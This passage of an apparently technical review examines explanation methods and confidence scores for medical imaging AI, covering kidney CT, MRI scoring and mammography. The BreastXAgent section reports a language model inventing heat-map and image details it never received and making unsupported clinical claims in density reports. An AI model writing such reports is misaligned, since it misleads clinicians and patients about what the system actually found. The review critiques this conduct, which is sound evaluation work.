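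Konala and Koppu (2026), in *Explainable and reliable kidney CT image classification using self-supervised DeiT-Tiny transformer*, split the collection image by image and report an accuracy of 99.16%. Their version has no patient identifiers, and they acknowledge that they can't rule out having the same patients in the training and test sets. This overlap seems almost certain, because Nabi, Tun and colleagues (2026), in *KDH-Net*, count only 217 patients in a version that groups the slices by patient, with an average of about 57 images each. Konala and Koppu also report 97.03% on images from Iraq, but they retrained the network on those images, and the task was only to detect stones.

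Nabi and colleagues kept each patient's slices together when splitting the data, which is the better design. They report an accuracy of 0.93, but their resampling analysis gives 0.857 (95% confidence interval 0.842 to 0.872, which excludes 0.93). Their network reached 0.99 on what appears to be the same collection without grouping slices by patient. Separating the patients therefore raised the error rate from about 1% to either 7% or 14%, depending on which accuracy is used. Only 25 of the 217 patients had tumours, so the test set probably contained about four of those 25.

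The maps themselves had little testing. Konala and Koppu made theirs for 15 images with Grad-CAM++, an extension of Grad-CAM, and measured how small the highlighted area was and how little it changed when they added noise to the image. A map that always marked the same small patch of spine would do well on both measures. Konala and Koppu also report that the network's attention had a "concentration" of 0.8956, defined as the smallest share of image patches that holds 80% of the attention. That share can't be much above 0.80 even if the attention is perfectly even, so either the figure or the definition must be wrong.

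Nabi and colleagues tested faithfulness by removing pixels from 200 images. The model's confidence fell by an average of 0.29 when they removed the regions that Grad-CAM had marked. They did not compare this with removing random regions of the same size, so it is hard to say how much of the fall came from damage to the image. They also report a deletion score of 0.59 and an insertion score of 0.42. If these are the usual areas under the confidence curve, a faithful map should have the lower score on deletion, not insertion. This is because a random pixel order would give equal scores if both tests filled in missing pixels the same way, and a faithful map should score lower than random on deletion and higher on insertion.

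The paper also leaves unclear which part of the network the maps explain. KDH-Net runs three networks side by side and combines their features, but the paper refers to a single final convolutional layer. If the maps came from only one of the three networks, they would leave out what the other two contributed.

Neither paper compares its maps with outlined lesions or reports a test in which clinicians used them. Konala and Koppu nevertheless conclude that their maps allow "reliable interpretation in clinical contexts". Nabi and colleagues more modestly say that clinicians can see whether the model focuses on plausible parts of the kidney, which tests plausibility rather than faithfulness. They also cite KiTS19, a public collection of 300 kidney tumour cases with outlines, which they could have used to run a pointing game or measure energy lift.

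## Explanations in clinical terms: measured features, named findings and similar cases

A heat map shows where the evidence is in an image but doesn't identify it. Explanations in clinical terms are meant to do so. They may list the measurements that changed the estimated probability of cancer, name findings such as fat inside the tumour, or show earlier cases that resemble the new one. Most of this work concerns masses rather than breast density, because density categories are already terms that radiologists use.

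### Dividing a prediction among measurements

A radiomics classifier calculates its answer from a list of measurements, so an obvious explanation is a number for how far each measurement raised or lowered the probability. The difficulty is that the effect of one measurement often depends on the others. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, dealt with this by adapting the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. They named the method SHAP. The contribution of feature i is:

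φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [f(S with i) − f(S)]

Here n is the number of features, S is a set of features that doesn't include i, |S| is the number of features in S, and f(S) is the prediction based on S alone. The sum covers every possible S. In effect, the program adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and φᵢ is the average change in the prediction when it adds i.

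Suppose a renal classifier uses two features, A and B. The predicted probability of cancer is 0.70 with neither feature, 0.80 with A alone, 0.60 with B alone and 0.75 with both. There are two possible orders:

| Order | Change when the program adds A | Change when the program adds B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.70 to 0.80: +0.10 | 0.80 to 0.75: −0.05 |
| B, then A | 0.60 to 0.75: +0.15 | 0.70 to 0.60: −0.10 |
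| Average | +0.125 | −0.075 |

The two contributions add up to 0.05, the difference between the starting value of 0.70 and the final prediction of 0.75. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy, and it resembles the completeness of Integrated Gradients. They prove that their method is the only additive one that has this property, gives a missing feature a contribution of zero, and never reduces a feature's contribution when its effect on the model grows.

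A classifier usually can't run with a measurement missing, so "with neither feature" needs a definition. Lundberg and Lee use the average prediction over cases that share the known values. To simplify the calculation, programs often fill the gaps with values from other patients, as though the features were independent. Tumour features seldom are, so the program may combine the diameter of a 2 cm mass with the volume of a 7 cm one. The contributions then depend partly on the model's predictions for tumours that can't exist. The number of feature sets doubles with each added feature, from 1,024 for 10 features to more than a billion for 30, so programs often estimate the contributions from a sample of sets.

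### A faithful number that nobody can check by eye

Wu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable multiphasic CT-based radiomic analysis*, applied SHAP to a random forest that separates benign from malignant renal tumours. They calculated 1,781 features for each contrast phase and kept 10. In their best model, which used the excretory phase, flatness had the largest influence. Flatness is the ratio of a tumour's smallest dimension to its largest, and runs from 0 for a flat shape to 1 for a sphere. A mass measuring 4 by 4 by 2 cm would score about 0.5.

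A radiologist can check a tumour's flatness with an on-screen ruler, and can also check how the researchers interpreted it. Higher flatness values raised the predicted probability of cancer. Wu and colleagues say this fits clinical practice, where doctors tend to suspect irregularly shaped tumours. But on their scale a higher value means a rounder tumour, and in another phase the malignant tumours also had higher sphericity. The pattern may be real, but it is close to the opposite of the clinical rule they cite. SHAP can correctly measure how much a feature contributed to a prediction even when people misread what the feature means.

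The next two features are much harder to check. One is the spread of the brightness values after the program takes their logarithms and excludes the extremes. The other is "energy", the sum of the squared brightness values in a smoothed copy of the scan. Because energy is a sum, it grows with the tumour. A round 4 cm mass contains about 2.4 times as many 1 mm cubes as a 3 cm one, so a large contribution from energy may partly reflect size.

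Suppose SHAP correctly shows that the brightness spread added 0.125 to the model's estimate of a patient's probability of cancer. The radiologist can check the tumour's outline but can't see whether the spread is 0.31 or 0.27, and no textbook says which value should be worrying. Another program could recompute the spread, but that would confirm only the arithmetic. Whether the spread is a good reason to suspect cancer depends on how well it predicts cancer in other patients.

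The study's figures for those other patients also need some caution. In the external test, the excretory-phase model had a sensitivity of 92.6%, a specificity of 77.4% and an accuracy of 76.4%. Accuracy at a given cut-off must fall between sensitivity and specificity, so either at least one figure is wrong or the figures come from different cut-offs.

### Findings first, diagnosis second

A concept bottleneck model has two stages. In the first, a network turns the image into a score between 0 and 1 for each finding on a list that people chose in advance. The second, much simpler stage calculates the diagnosis from those scores alone.

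Suppose a model for clear cell kidney cancer uses three findings on MRI, and its second stage is:

total = −1 + 2 × (microscopic fat) + 1.5 × (intense early enhancement) − 2 × (dark on T2-weighted images)

T2-weighted images are MRI images on which fluid looks bright. If the scores are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the total is 1.8, which a standard formula converts to a probability of 0.86. A radiologist looks at the scan, decides that the tumour contains no fat and changes the fat score to 0. The total falls to 0 and the probability to 0.50. The radiologist has checked a finding in the usual way, corrected it and seen how much the diagnosis depended on it. A SHAP chart doesn't let the radiologist do this with a texture value.

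Thapa, Quest and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, added a bottleneck to networks that were already trained, including one for ovarian masses on ultrasound at the Mayo Clinic. They translated the network's internal features into those of BioMedCLIP, a model trained on about 15 million medical images paired with text, which let them score 34 findings, such as ascites (fluid in the abdomen) and papillary projections (small growths into a cyst).

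Thapa and colleagues then automated the corrections. When the model gets a case wrong, the program ranks the findings by how strongly each affects the score for the right diagnosis. It sets the top finding to "present" or "absent" and recalculates the answer. If neither setting works, it tries every combination of settings for the top two findings, then the top three, until the answer changes. The researchers used the corrected cases to retrain the second stage.

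This procedure requires the correct diagnosis in advance, so it is more useful to developers looking for faults in a model than to a clinician with an undiagnosed patient, though the clinician can still change a finding by hand. Thapa and colleagues also describe it as separating causal findings from spurious ones. If changing a finding changes the answer, the second stage depends on that finding. Judging whether the finding is related to the disease takes medical knowledge, which is presumably why they consulted clinical experts.

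### How information can leak past the findings

Correcting a finding works as intended only if its score carries no other information. Developers often train both stages together, which favours any pattern in the scores that improves the diagnosis. For instance, the first stage might give microscopic fat a score of 0.93 in large tumours and 0.88 in small ones, although the fat is equally obvious in both. The second stage can use that difference to take account of size, which isn't on the list of findings.

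Researchers call this leakage. The radiologist sees "microscopic fat: 0.9" on the screen and agrees, but nothing shows that the tumour's size has affected the diagnosis. Leakage also interferes with corrections. If the radiologist correctly raises the score to 1 because the fat is clearly present, the change removes the hidden information about size, and the diagnosis may get worse.

Developers can reduce leakage by training the first stage only to recognize the findings, and by passing on a yes or no, which can hold much less extra information than a decimal. But a faint finding then counts as much as an obvious one. If accuracy falls sharply after rounding, the decimals contained useful information, though that could be uncertainty about the findings rather than leakage. The Mayo model takes its scores from a network built for the diagnosis itself, so leakage is a real possibility, and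 Thapa and colleagues report no test for it.

### A score that radiologists work out themselves

The clear cell likelihood score has the same two stages as a concept bottleneck, but a radiologist carries out both. Researchers at UT Southwestern Medical Center introduced it in 2017 and revised it in 2022. The score runs from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely) and indicates how likely a small solid renal mass is to be clear cell cancer, typically the most aggressive of the common kidney cancers.

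*Renal Mass Imaging with MRI Clear Cell Likelihood Score* (Shetty, Fraum and colleagues, 2023) explains that the radiologist first checks that the score applies. More than 25% of the mass must brighten after contrast, because a mostly cystic mass has its own classification. The mass must also contain no visible fat, because visible fat almost always indicates an angiomyolipoma. The radiologist then follows a flowchart based on six features, assessing the first three for every mass and the others only where the flowchart requires them.

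Ning, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic performance of the clear cell likelihood score*, had three radiologists score 293 masses of up to 7 cm independently, and measured how well they agreed on most of the features:

| Feature | What the radiologist decides | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| T2 signal | Whether most of the mass is brighter than, similar to or darker than the kidney's outer layer (the cortex) | 0.53 |
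| Early enhancement | Whether the mass brightens less than 40% as much as the cortex, 40% to 75% as much, or more | 0.70* |
| Microscopic fat | Whether the mass darkens on an image timed so that the signals from fat and water cancel out | 0.39 |
| Segmental enhancement inversion | Whether the parts that brighten early fade later, while the other parts brighten | 0.17 |
| Arterial-to-delayed ratio | Whether the early brightening is at least 1.5 times the late brightening | 0.46* |
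| Diffusion restriction | Whether water moves much less freely in the mass than in the cortex | Not given |
| Final score | 1 to 5 | 0.62 |

(The starred figures are intraclass correlations, which suit continuous measurements, and the others are kappas.)

RSNA's *MR Scoring Algorithm Can Help Radiologists Determine Next Steps for Renal Masses* gives the example of a 56-year-old woman with a 3.2 cm mass. The mass was brighter than the cortex on T2-weighted images and contained microscopic fat. Soon after contrast was given, it brightened more than 75% as much as the cortex did. Both readers gave it a score of 5, and surgery confirmed clear cell cancer. A mass that is dark on T2-weighted images and brightens only mildly is more likely to be papillary cancer, while enhancement inversion suggests oncocytoma.

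Zhong, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Is there enough evidence supporting the clinical adoption*, pooled six MRI studies of masses up to 4 cm. Counting a score of 4 or 5 as positive, they found 82% sensitivity and 76% specificity. They called the performance promising but rated the evidence for routine use as weak, mainly because the studies included too few cases.

Ivan Pedrosa, one of the score's developers, told RSNA that it doesn't estimate the probability of cancer. A mass with a score of 1 may be a papillary cancer. The score therefore can't replace a program that separates benign from malignant masses, and the accuracy figures for the two are not comparable.

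The meaning of each score also varies from one group of patients to another. These are the shares of masses that proved to be clear cell cancer in two studies that Shetty and colleagues cite:

| Score | Masses of any size | Masses up to 4 cm, several centres |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 6% |
| 2 | 6% | 38% |
| 3 | 35% | 33% |
| 4 | 78% | 72% |
| 5 | 93% | 81% |

*Update on Renal Cell Carcinoma Diagnosis with Novel Imaging Approaches* repeats only the first set of figures, which makes a score of 2 look much safer than it was in the small masses the score was designed for. In the Chinese hospital that Ning and colleagues studied, 68% of masses with a score of 3 were clear cell cancers, compared with 78% of all tumours there, so a score of 3 lowered the probability of clear cell cancer only a little.

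A radiologist can check every step of the score against the scan, but agreement between readers was often poor. For enhancement inversion, it was only slightly better than chance. This may be partly because the feature suggests oncocytoma, and only three of the 293 tumours were oncocytomas. Kappa tends to be low for rare findings even when readers seldom disagree. Rarity is less likely to explain the poor agreement on microscopic fat, which is one of the main signs of clear cell cancer. Readers agreed more on the final score than on most of the individual features, perhaps because different combinations of features can give the same score.

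Because the rule is open, other doctors can propose changes and argue about them. Ning and colleagues tried adding one point (up to the maximum of 5) if a mass contained dead tissue or had partly turned into cysts, since both are common in clear cell cancer. Sensitivity rose from 74% to 92%, while specificity fell from 91% to 88%, which means about two more of the 64 other tumours were mistaken for clear cell cancer. A letter writer objected that the two findings differ under the microscope. Ning and Wang (2026), in *Reply to the Letter to the Editor*, agreed, but explained that they had used them as signs on MRI, where neither kind of area brightens after contrast. The people reading the scans had also agreed better on whether either finding was present (kappa 0.76) than on dead tissue alone (0.49). The new rule still needs testing at other hospitals.

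### Similar cases

Radiologists often compare a difficult scan with cases they remember. Prototype networks are built around such comparisons. The best known is ProtoPNet, from 2019. *This looks like what* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025) describes it and surveys 53 papers on the approach.

ProtoPNet's convolutional layers turn an image into a grid, with a list of numbers at each position. A prototype is a list of the same length. The program compares every prototype with every position on the grid and keeps the highest similarity score for each prototype. For each diagnosis, the last layer multiplies these scores by fixed weights and adds up the results. During training, the program replaces each prototype with the numbers for the closest patch from a training image, so that it can show the user that patch.

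For example, a breast mass with a spiky edge might match a patch from an earlier cancer with a similarity of 3.0. That prototype has a weight of 1.2 for "malignant", so it adds 3.0 × 1.2 = 3.6 to the malignant score. A second cancer prototype adds 0.5 × 1.0, which brings the total to 4.1. The best matches with benign prototypes add up to 1.9, so the model classifies the mass as malignant. The radiologist can check the sum, compare the patches and, if the hospital has kept the pathology result, see what the earlier mass turned out to be.

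In *Human-Aligned Deep Learning*, Carloni (2025) trained ProtoPNet on mammograms to classify breast masses and asked a radiologist to judge the quality of the prototypes, whether the matches made clinical sense and whether the explanations as a whole were relevant. Carloni concludes that the explanations were in line with the radiologist's view. This result is encouraging, but it reflects only one expert's judgement of whether the explanations were plausible.

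In explanations based on similar cases, it is unclear what "similar" means. The similarity score compares lists of numbers inside the network and doesn't show whether two patches match in shape, brightness or texture. Elhadri and colleagues describe an experiment by Kim and colleagues with photographs of birds, in which a related model gave scores of 0.960 to 0.993 to pairs that may look quite different to a person. A radiologist who sees a smooth mass matched with a spiky one can't tell whether the model made a mistake or matched some other property of the tissue.

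Medical images seem to make this worse. Elhadri and colleagues report that prototypes in medical models often represent irrelevant regions or duplicate one another, and that the displayed patch may not line up with the part of the image that produced the match. A rectangular patch also contains several features, so a radiologist who expects a spiky edge to matter may assume that the edge produced the match.

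A close match with an earlier case may prove little about a renal mass. A new mass could closely resemble an earlier oncocytoma, to both the model and the radiologist, and still be chromophobe cancer. Similar cases would help more if the program showed the ten closest ones with their pathology results. If these included both benign and malignant tumours, the radiologist would see that appearance alone can't establish whether the new mass is benign.

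### Altered images

A counterfactual image is a copy of the scan, changed just enough that the program gives a different answer. If the program labels a mass malignant, the counterfactual might show the same mass with a smoother edge, which the program labels benign. The radiologist can compare the two images and judge whether the difference makes medical sense.

Most methods use a second network to draw the altered picture. Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) object in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* that this explains one black box with another, and that a change in the picture may come from the way the second network draws rather than from the classifier. Their method alters a small area of the scan, using brightness values from similar scans that the classifier has labelled as diseased, until the classifier's answer changes. They tested it on brain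 MRI and skin lesions. The method is meant to find changes that would fool the classifier, so the result need not look like real disease. This makes it more useful to someone auditing the software than to a radiologist reading a scan.

Small findings are a problem for methods that redraw the image. In *Towards generating more interpretable counterfactuals via concept vectors*, Maksudov, Curran and Mileo (2025) made the heart on a chest X-ray look larger or smaller. The changed area overlapped reasonably well with the region experts had marked (0.36, where 1 is a perfect match), but for lung nodules the overlap was below 0.001. The same problem might arise with small renal masses.

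### Should the model be readable from the start?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University who helped develop ProtoPNet, argued in 2019 that people making high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead of relying on explanations of black boxes. An explanation that matched a black box in every case could replace it, so an explanation simpler than the model must be wrong in some cases, and the user doesn't know which. Rudin also disputes the common belief that interpretable models are less accurate, especially when the inputs are meaningful measurements.

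The two-feature example shows what Rudin means. SHAP gives A a contribution of +0.125, so someone reading the chart would expect a probability of 0.825 with A alone, but the model gives 0.80. The contributions add up correctly for this patient but don't describe what the model would predict for a slightly different one. Lundberg and Lee accept that a simple model is its own best explanation. They developed SHAP because the most accurate models for large datasets are often too complex to serve as their own explanations.

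One reply to Rudin is that readability may cost accuracy. Thapa and colleagues compared their bottleneck models, after retraining, with models that had no bottleneck:

| Test images | Accuracy without bottleneck | Accuracy with bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Ovarian ultrasound, 164 images like the training data | 89.0% | 85.0% |
| Ovarian ultrasound, 644 images unlike the training data | 73.0% | 75.3% |
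| Chest X-rays, five conditions | 53.7% | 59.0% |

The loss in the first row is six or seven images, so it could be chance. The gain in the second is about 15 images, but the AUC barely changed (0.840 without the bottleneck and 0.839 with it). The bottleneck model was no better at ranking the masses, so the gain probably came from a cut-off that happened to suit these images. On the chest X-rays, the AUC did rise, from 0.82 to 0.84, though the bottleneck had also learned from findings in the radiologists' reports. These results don't show a large drop in performance, but the tests are too small to rule out one that would matter to patients.

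Making a model readable can also make it less accurate, because it restricts what goes into the model. A CT version of the clear cell likelihood score uses only the early brightness of the mass relative to the cortex and how uneven the mass looks. In the three studies that Zhong and colleagues pooled, its sensitivity was 80%, close to that of the MRI version, but its specificity was only 59%. A network could use everything else in the CT scan, but nobody could then follow how it reached its result. The fairest way to measure the loss of accuracy would be to have radiologists score a set of masses for clear cell cancer and run a network trained to detect it on the same scans.

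The other reply is that some of these models only look readable. ProtoPNet's last layer is a simple sum, but the similarity scores it adds up come from the same kind of convolutional network that a black-box model uses. A bottleneck that leaks has the same weakness. Named measurements don't guarantee readability either, since no radiologist could follow one patient's 107 features through the long sequence of decision trees that Häntze and colleagues used.

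This objection applies less to the clear cell likelihood score, because a radiologist does the first stage and can point to the tissue. If one radiologist gives a mass a 3 and another gives it a 5, they can go back through the steps. They may find that only one of them saw microscopic fat, and can then look together at the images that would show it.

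## Confidence scores and written explanations

A radiologist with a long worklist may skip the heat map and the list of findings and read only a number or a sentence of text. Cancer-detection programs for mammography often give a suspicion score from 0 to 100, and a reader can naturally take a score of 87 to mean an 87% chance of cancer.

### Why a score of 87 is not an 87% chance of cancer

Lee, Hong and Kim (2024), in *Positive Predictive Values of Abnormality Scores*, checked what such scores meant at a Korean hospital. They took 656 breasts that the program Lunit Insight MMG had scored 10 or higher, and used biopsies, follow-up and further imaging to establish which had cancer:

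| Score | Cancer, screening mammograms | Cancer, diagnostic mammograms |
|---|---|---|
| 10–49 | 5.1% (12 of 235) | 14.9% (26 of 174) |
| 50–69 | 29.0% (9 of 31) | 37.2% (16 of 43) |
| 70–89 | 57.9% (11 of 19) | 71.0% (22 of 31) |
| 90–100 | 96.3% (26 of 27) | 94.8% (91 of 96) |

(Women have diagnostic mammograms because of a symptom, such as a lump.)

Higher scores meant a higher risk, but a score of 87 falls in a band where 58% of the screened breasts had cancer. Few breasts fell in that band, and the true share may be lower because the study left out 117 breasts without enough follow-up, most of them probably healthy. Individual cases can also be far from the average. One breast that scored 98 had an inflammation, while one that scored 29 had an invasive cancer.

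Part of the reason is the mix of cases in training. Lunit (2026) gives the share of cancers in its training data as more than 30%, whereas fewer than 1% of women at a screening clinic have cancer. Suppose a network's score is an accurate probability for a group in which 30% have cancer. To apply it to another group, someone has to adjust the odds:

new odds = odds from the score × (odds of cancer in the new group / odds of cancer in training)

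A score of 0.87 corresponds to odds of 0.87/0.13, or 6.7. If 0.9% of the new group have cancer, the new odds are about 0.14, a probability of 12%. The Korean screening figure is much higher than 12%, so Lunit presumably doesn't show the raw output of such a network. The company describes its score as "AI confidence level not severity". A score of 87 therefore doesn't measure how advanced a tumour is, but the description doesn't define how the score relates to the actual risk.

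Some scores are ranks. Transpara, which also estimates cancer risk, grades examinations from 1 to 10 and aims to put about 10% of them in each grade, according to *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms*. A score of 10 therefore puts an examination in the most suspicious tenth, and most women in that tenth must be healthy. Bergan, Larsen and colleagues (2024), in *AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study*, found cancer in 6.7% of the 10,406 Norwegian examinations that scored 10.

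In *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, about 46% of the examinations with a score of 10 were cancers. This share was higher than in the other dataset because researchers had deliberately included many cancers, which made up 9% of the examinations instead of 0.9%. The program was no better at finding cancers, since about 80% of them scored 10 in both datasets.

A more useful display would give the frequency of cancer for each score band. For its own 10-point score, MammoScreen (2025) reports cancer in about 1 in 9 screening examinations in the highest band, 1 in 100 in the middle band and 1 in 1,520 in the lowest.

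### Measuring calibration

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, describe the most popular measure of how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy, the expected calibration error. The tester sorts cases into bins according to the model's confidence in the category it chose, then compares confidence with accuracy in each bin:

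calibration error = Σ (cases in bin / all cases) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Suppose a model classifies 100 masses with 90% confidence and gets 80 right, and another 100 with 70% confidence and gets 65 right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.10 and 0.05, and each bin holds half the cases, so the calibration error is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.075, an average gap of 7.5 percentage points.

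The error depends on how the cases are divided into bins. If the model had got 90 of the cases in the 70% group right, it would have been underconfident in that group and overconfident in the other. With two bins, the error would be 0.15. With a single bin, the average confidence would be 80% and the accuracy 85%, so the error would be 0.05. The measure is also unreliable in small test sets.

A model can have a low calibration error without being useful. In a group of renal masses of which 80% are malignant, a program that called every mass malignant with 80% confidence would have a calibration error of zero, but it would never identify a benign mass. The Brier score, which averages the squared differences between the probabilities and the true answers, is calculated without bins and reflects both calibration and how well the model classifies.

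Developers can often correct overconfidence after training. One method, temperature scaling, divides the network's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. With two categories, a constant of about 1.6 turns 90% into 80% and 70% into 63%, which would almost remove the error in the original example. The correction changes the confidence scores but not the category assigned to each case.

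### A new hospital or scanner

A correction fitted at one hospital may be wrong at another if the share of patients with the disease differs. Suppose a renal model is calibrated on surgical patients, 80% of whom had cancer, and then used in a surveillance clinic where 60% do. A score of 0.70 would then correspond to a 47% probability of cancer under the odds formula. This assumes that the tumours otherwise look the same in both groups, which is unlikely.

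A network may also interpret images from a new scanner poorly without reporting lower confidence. Roschewitz and colleagues trained density networks on mammograms from one scanner model and tested them on images from five others and on synthetic images from the original scanner model. They compared ways of correcting confidence in this and seven other image-classification tasks.

For single networks, the most reliable corrections used photographs of textures unrelated to the task. When fitting the correction, the researchers labelled these photographs as equally likely to belong to every category, so each density category got 25%. This lowers the program's confidence overall, which probably explains why calibration on familiar images got worse in several tasks. A developer can therefore lower a program's confidence in advance, but would need graded images from the new scanner to know how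 much to lower it.

Simulated images are a poor substitute for real ones when testing how a model will perform on a different scanner. In *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026), tests on mammograms altered in standard ways suggested that changing scanners would do little harm, but AUC fell substantially on real images from other scanners. A more realistic simulation predicted the direction of the change in 96% of model and scanner combinations but underestimated its size. The tests did not measure calibration, which can fail even when AUC does not fall.

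### What would justify calling a density grade "certain"?

Allegretto reports that the density display at Yale sorted its confidence ratings into three levels: certain (above 87.4%), reasonably certain (73.7% to 87.4%) and uncertain (below 73.7%). Such precise cut-offs presumably came from data, but Allegretto doesn't explain how the developers chose them.

The software was probably Visage Breast Density, which runs on the same imaging platform. According to the FDA clearance summary available from Innolitics, its network calculates a likelihood for each of four categories and combines the results from separate images into one grade. The company tested it on 500 examinations from one site and 700 from another, and compared its grades with the consensus of three radiologists at each site. The summary covers accuracy but doesn't mention calibration or certainty levels.

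To justify the cut-offs, the developers would need to show how often the program's grades at each confidence level match those of a panel that hasn't seen them. If the ratings were calibrated, about one in eight grades at 87.4% would differ from the panel's, so "certain" is too strong a label. Since density has no independent ground truth, a fairer standard might be that the program agrees with the panel as often as another radiologist would. The 99.3% agreement at Yale can't show whether the program meets that standard, because the readers had seen its grades.

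The cut-offs also do not take into account which category came second. Suppose one breast gets 0.50 for C and 0.48 for B, and another 0.50 for C and 0.48 for D. The display would label both uncertain, but only the doubt between B and C could change whether a woman's tissue is described as dense in her US summary. Showing all four likelihoods would let the radiologist see which boundary is in doubt.

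Fan (2025), in *Integrating Explainability and Uncertainty Estimation in Medical AI*, points out that a single confidence score does not show where the doubt comes from. If a breast is near the boundary between two density grades, either grade is defensible, but if the image is unlike anything in the training data, the radiologist should probably disregard the program's grade.

Researchers have tested a certainty measure more thoroughly in cancer screening. In one strategy, AI alone reads the examinations it classifies as certain, and radiologists read the rest (AJMC). The AI classified 61.9% of examinations as uncertain, and the strategy recalled 23.7 women per 1,000 examinations, compared with 23.9 for standard reading by two radiologists. The AUC was higher for the "certain" examinations than for the others (AJMC), so the label separated more reliable answers from less reliable ones.

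### Can a heat map flag an error better than confidence?

If confidence scores are unreliable, a radiologist might check the heat map instead, expecting a wrong answer to come with an odd-looking map. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested this expectation on chest X-rays. They trained a convolutional network and a transformer on images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, and ran both on 25,554 other X-rays from NIH, Stanford Hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network made 303,768 decisions about whether a finding was present. Between 47% and 66% of the findings the networks flagged were false alarms, depending on the network and site.

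The researchers measured confidence as the distance between the network's score and the cut-off for flagging a finding. To measure how plausible a heat map looked, they calculated its enrichment:

enrichment = share of the heat inside the chest region / share of the image that the region covers

If the chest region covers 60% of the image and contains 90% of the heat, the enrichment is 1.5. An even map scores 1.

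They then calculated an AUC for how well each signal separated correct flags from wrong ones. These are the results for the convolutional network with Grad-CAM:

| Site | Confidence alone | Heat map alone | Change from adding the heat map to a confidence-based detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.646 | 0.484 | +0.002 |
| Stanford | 0.607 | 0.487 | −0.009 |
| Hanoi | 0.685 | 0.618 | −0.023 |

The detector in the last column combined the network's confidence with how much its answer changed when the X-ray was mirrored. The researchers fitted it at NIH and applied it unchanged elsewhere. For the transformer, adding the heat map changed the result by less than 0.005 at every site. The confidence intervals rule out a gain of more than 0.011 for either network.

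In Hanoi, the heat map made the convolutional network's error detector worse because the link between the maps and the network's errors had reversed. At NIH, after adjusting for confidence, findings whose maps were concentrated on the chest were slightly more often wrong, so the detector learned to rate them as more likely errors. In Hanoi, such findings were more often right. Two other explanation methods, LIME and SHAP, showed a similar change. Much of the change probably came from differences in which findings the network flagged at each hospital and how often each was wrong. Some of the NIH "errors" may also have been real findings, because the labels there came from automated searches of radiology reports.

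Refitting the detector on local cases didn't help it recognize false alarms. It did help with missed findings for both networks at Stanford, with gains of 0.030 and 0.052, and for the convolutional network in Hanoi, with a gain of 0.024. A hospital would need its own labelled cases to get this benefit, and Chapagai and colleagues think it would do better to use them to adjust the cut-offs and confidence scores.

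The convolutional network's mathematics helps explain why the map added so little. Before Grad-CAM removes the negative values, the values in its map add up to a multiple of the network's score minus a constant. The map shows how the evidence for the score is spread over the image, so it is not a separate check on that evidence. A confident false alarm is based on strong evidence, usually inside the chest, as is a correct finding.

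Confidence was a better guide than map concentration to which flags were wrong, but still a modest one. In Hanoi, 56.6% of the convolutional network's flags were wrong. Keeping only the more confident half lowered this to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the most concentrated maps lowered it to 50.3%. The cut-offs for flagging a finding also transferred badly between sites. The network caught 0.8% of the cases of fluid in the lungs at Stanford, compared with 42.4% at NIH, although its scores still separated X-rays with fluid from those without reasonably well.

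The study had no human readers, and enrichment is a crude summary. A radiologist can see that a map marks a rib or a patch of normal lung, but enrichment counts both as inside the chest. The result is therefore strong evidence against an automatic alarm based on enrichment, but weaker evidence about what an expert could notice.

### Reports with reasons that nobody calculated

A language model that turns a program's output into fluent sentences can include reasons that no part of the system has calculated. *BreastXAgent* (Turab, Vavekanand and Fatima, 2026) describes a system that writes breast density reports. An existing network assigns the category, and Grad-CAM produces a heat map. A language model, Llama 3.1 8B, then receives the category and its description, the confidence score, the name of the heat map file and a note that Grad-CAM shows relative activation, not tissue composition.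 It doesn't receive the mammogram or the heat map itself, so it has no basis for describing either.

Without strict instructions, the language model described image details it had not been given. In one example, it had only a density category of B and a confidence score of 0.78, but it wrote that Grad-CAM "clearly shows scattered fibroglandular density localised to the upper outer quadrant", suggested benign changes and mentioned follow-up.

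Turab and colleagues compared five ways of writing reports on 160 mammograms:

| Method | Overstated the heat map | Made unsupported clinical claims | Passed all safety checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 75.0% | 62.5% | 12.5% |
| Strict instructions added | 12.5% | 6.3% | 81.3% |
| Wording also adjusted to the confidence level | 6.3% | 6.3% | 87.5% |
| Full system, with a phrase filter | 0% | 0% | 100% |
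| Fixed template, no language model | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The filter searches each report for forbidden phrases, such as "cancer", "located at", "proves" and "biopsy". If it finds one, the system discards the report and prints a fixed text with the category and confidence. This happened in 6.3% of cases.

A filter that matches banned phrases does not check whether claims are true. If it bans "cancer", it would reject the true sentence "This report does not assess cancer" but accept an invented location described in words that aren't on the list. The paper's sample report places the strongest activation in the central-to-lower part of the breast and suggests that internal tissue patterns drove the grade. Either the language model made up these details or it received more information than the paper describes.

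Other results raise doubts about the filter. When the researchers removed the strict instructions but apparently left the filter in place, every report made overstated claims about the heat map. The filter must have missed those claims, unless the researchers had also switched it off. The percentages in the table are all multiples of one-sixteenth, as they would be if they came from 16 mammograms instead of 160, so they may be less precise than they look.

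The test checked only the wording of reports, so a report that repeated a wrong density grade could pass every check. The fixed template was as safe as the full system and scored lower only on "utility" (68.8% compared with 100%), a composite of completeness, safety and awareness of confidence. The paper reports no clinicians' ratings of usefulness. A template seems the better choice for an output of one letter and one number.

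Describing a confidence score in words doesn't make it more reliable either. BreastXAgent labels a score of 0.85 or more "high" confidence and anything below 0.70 "low". A score of 0.86 would be "high" in its report but only "reasonably certain" on the Yale display, and neither source shows how often grades with that score are right.

### Using one AI to check another

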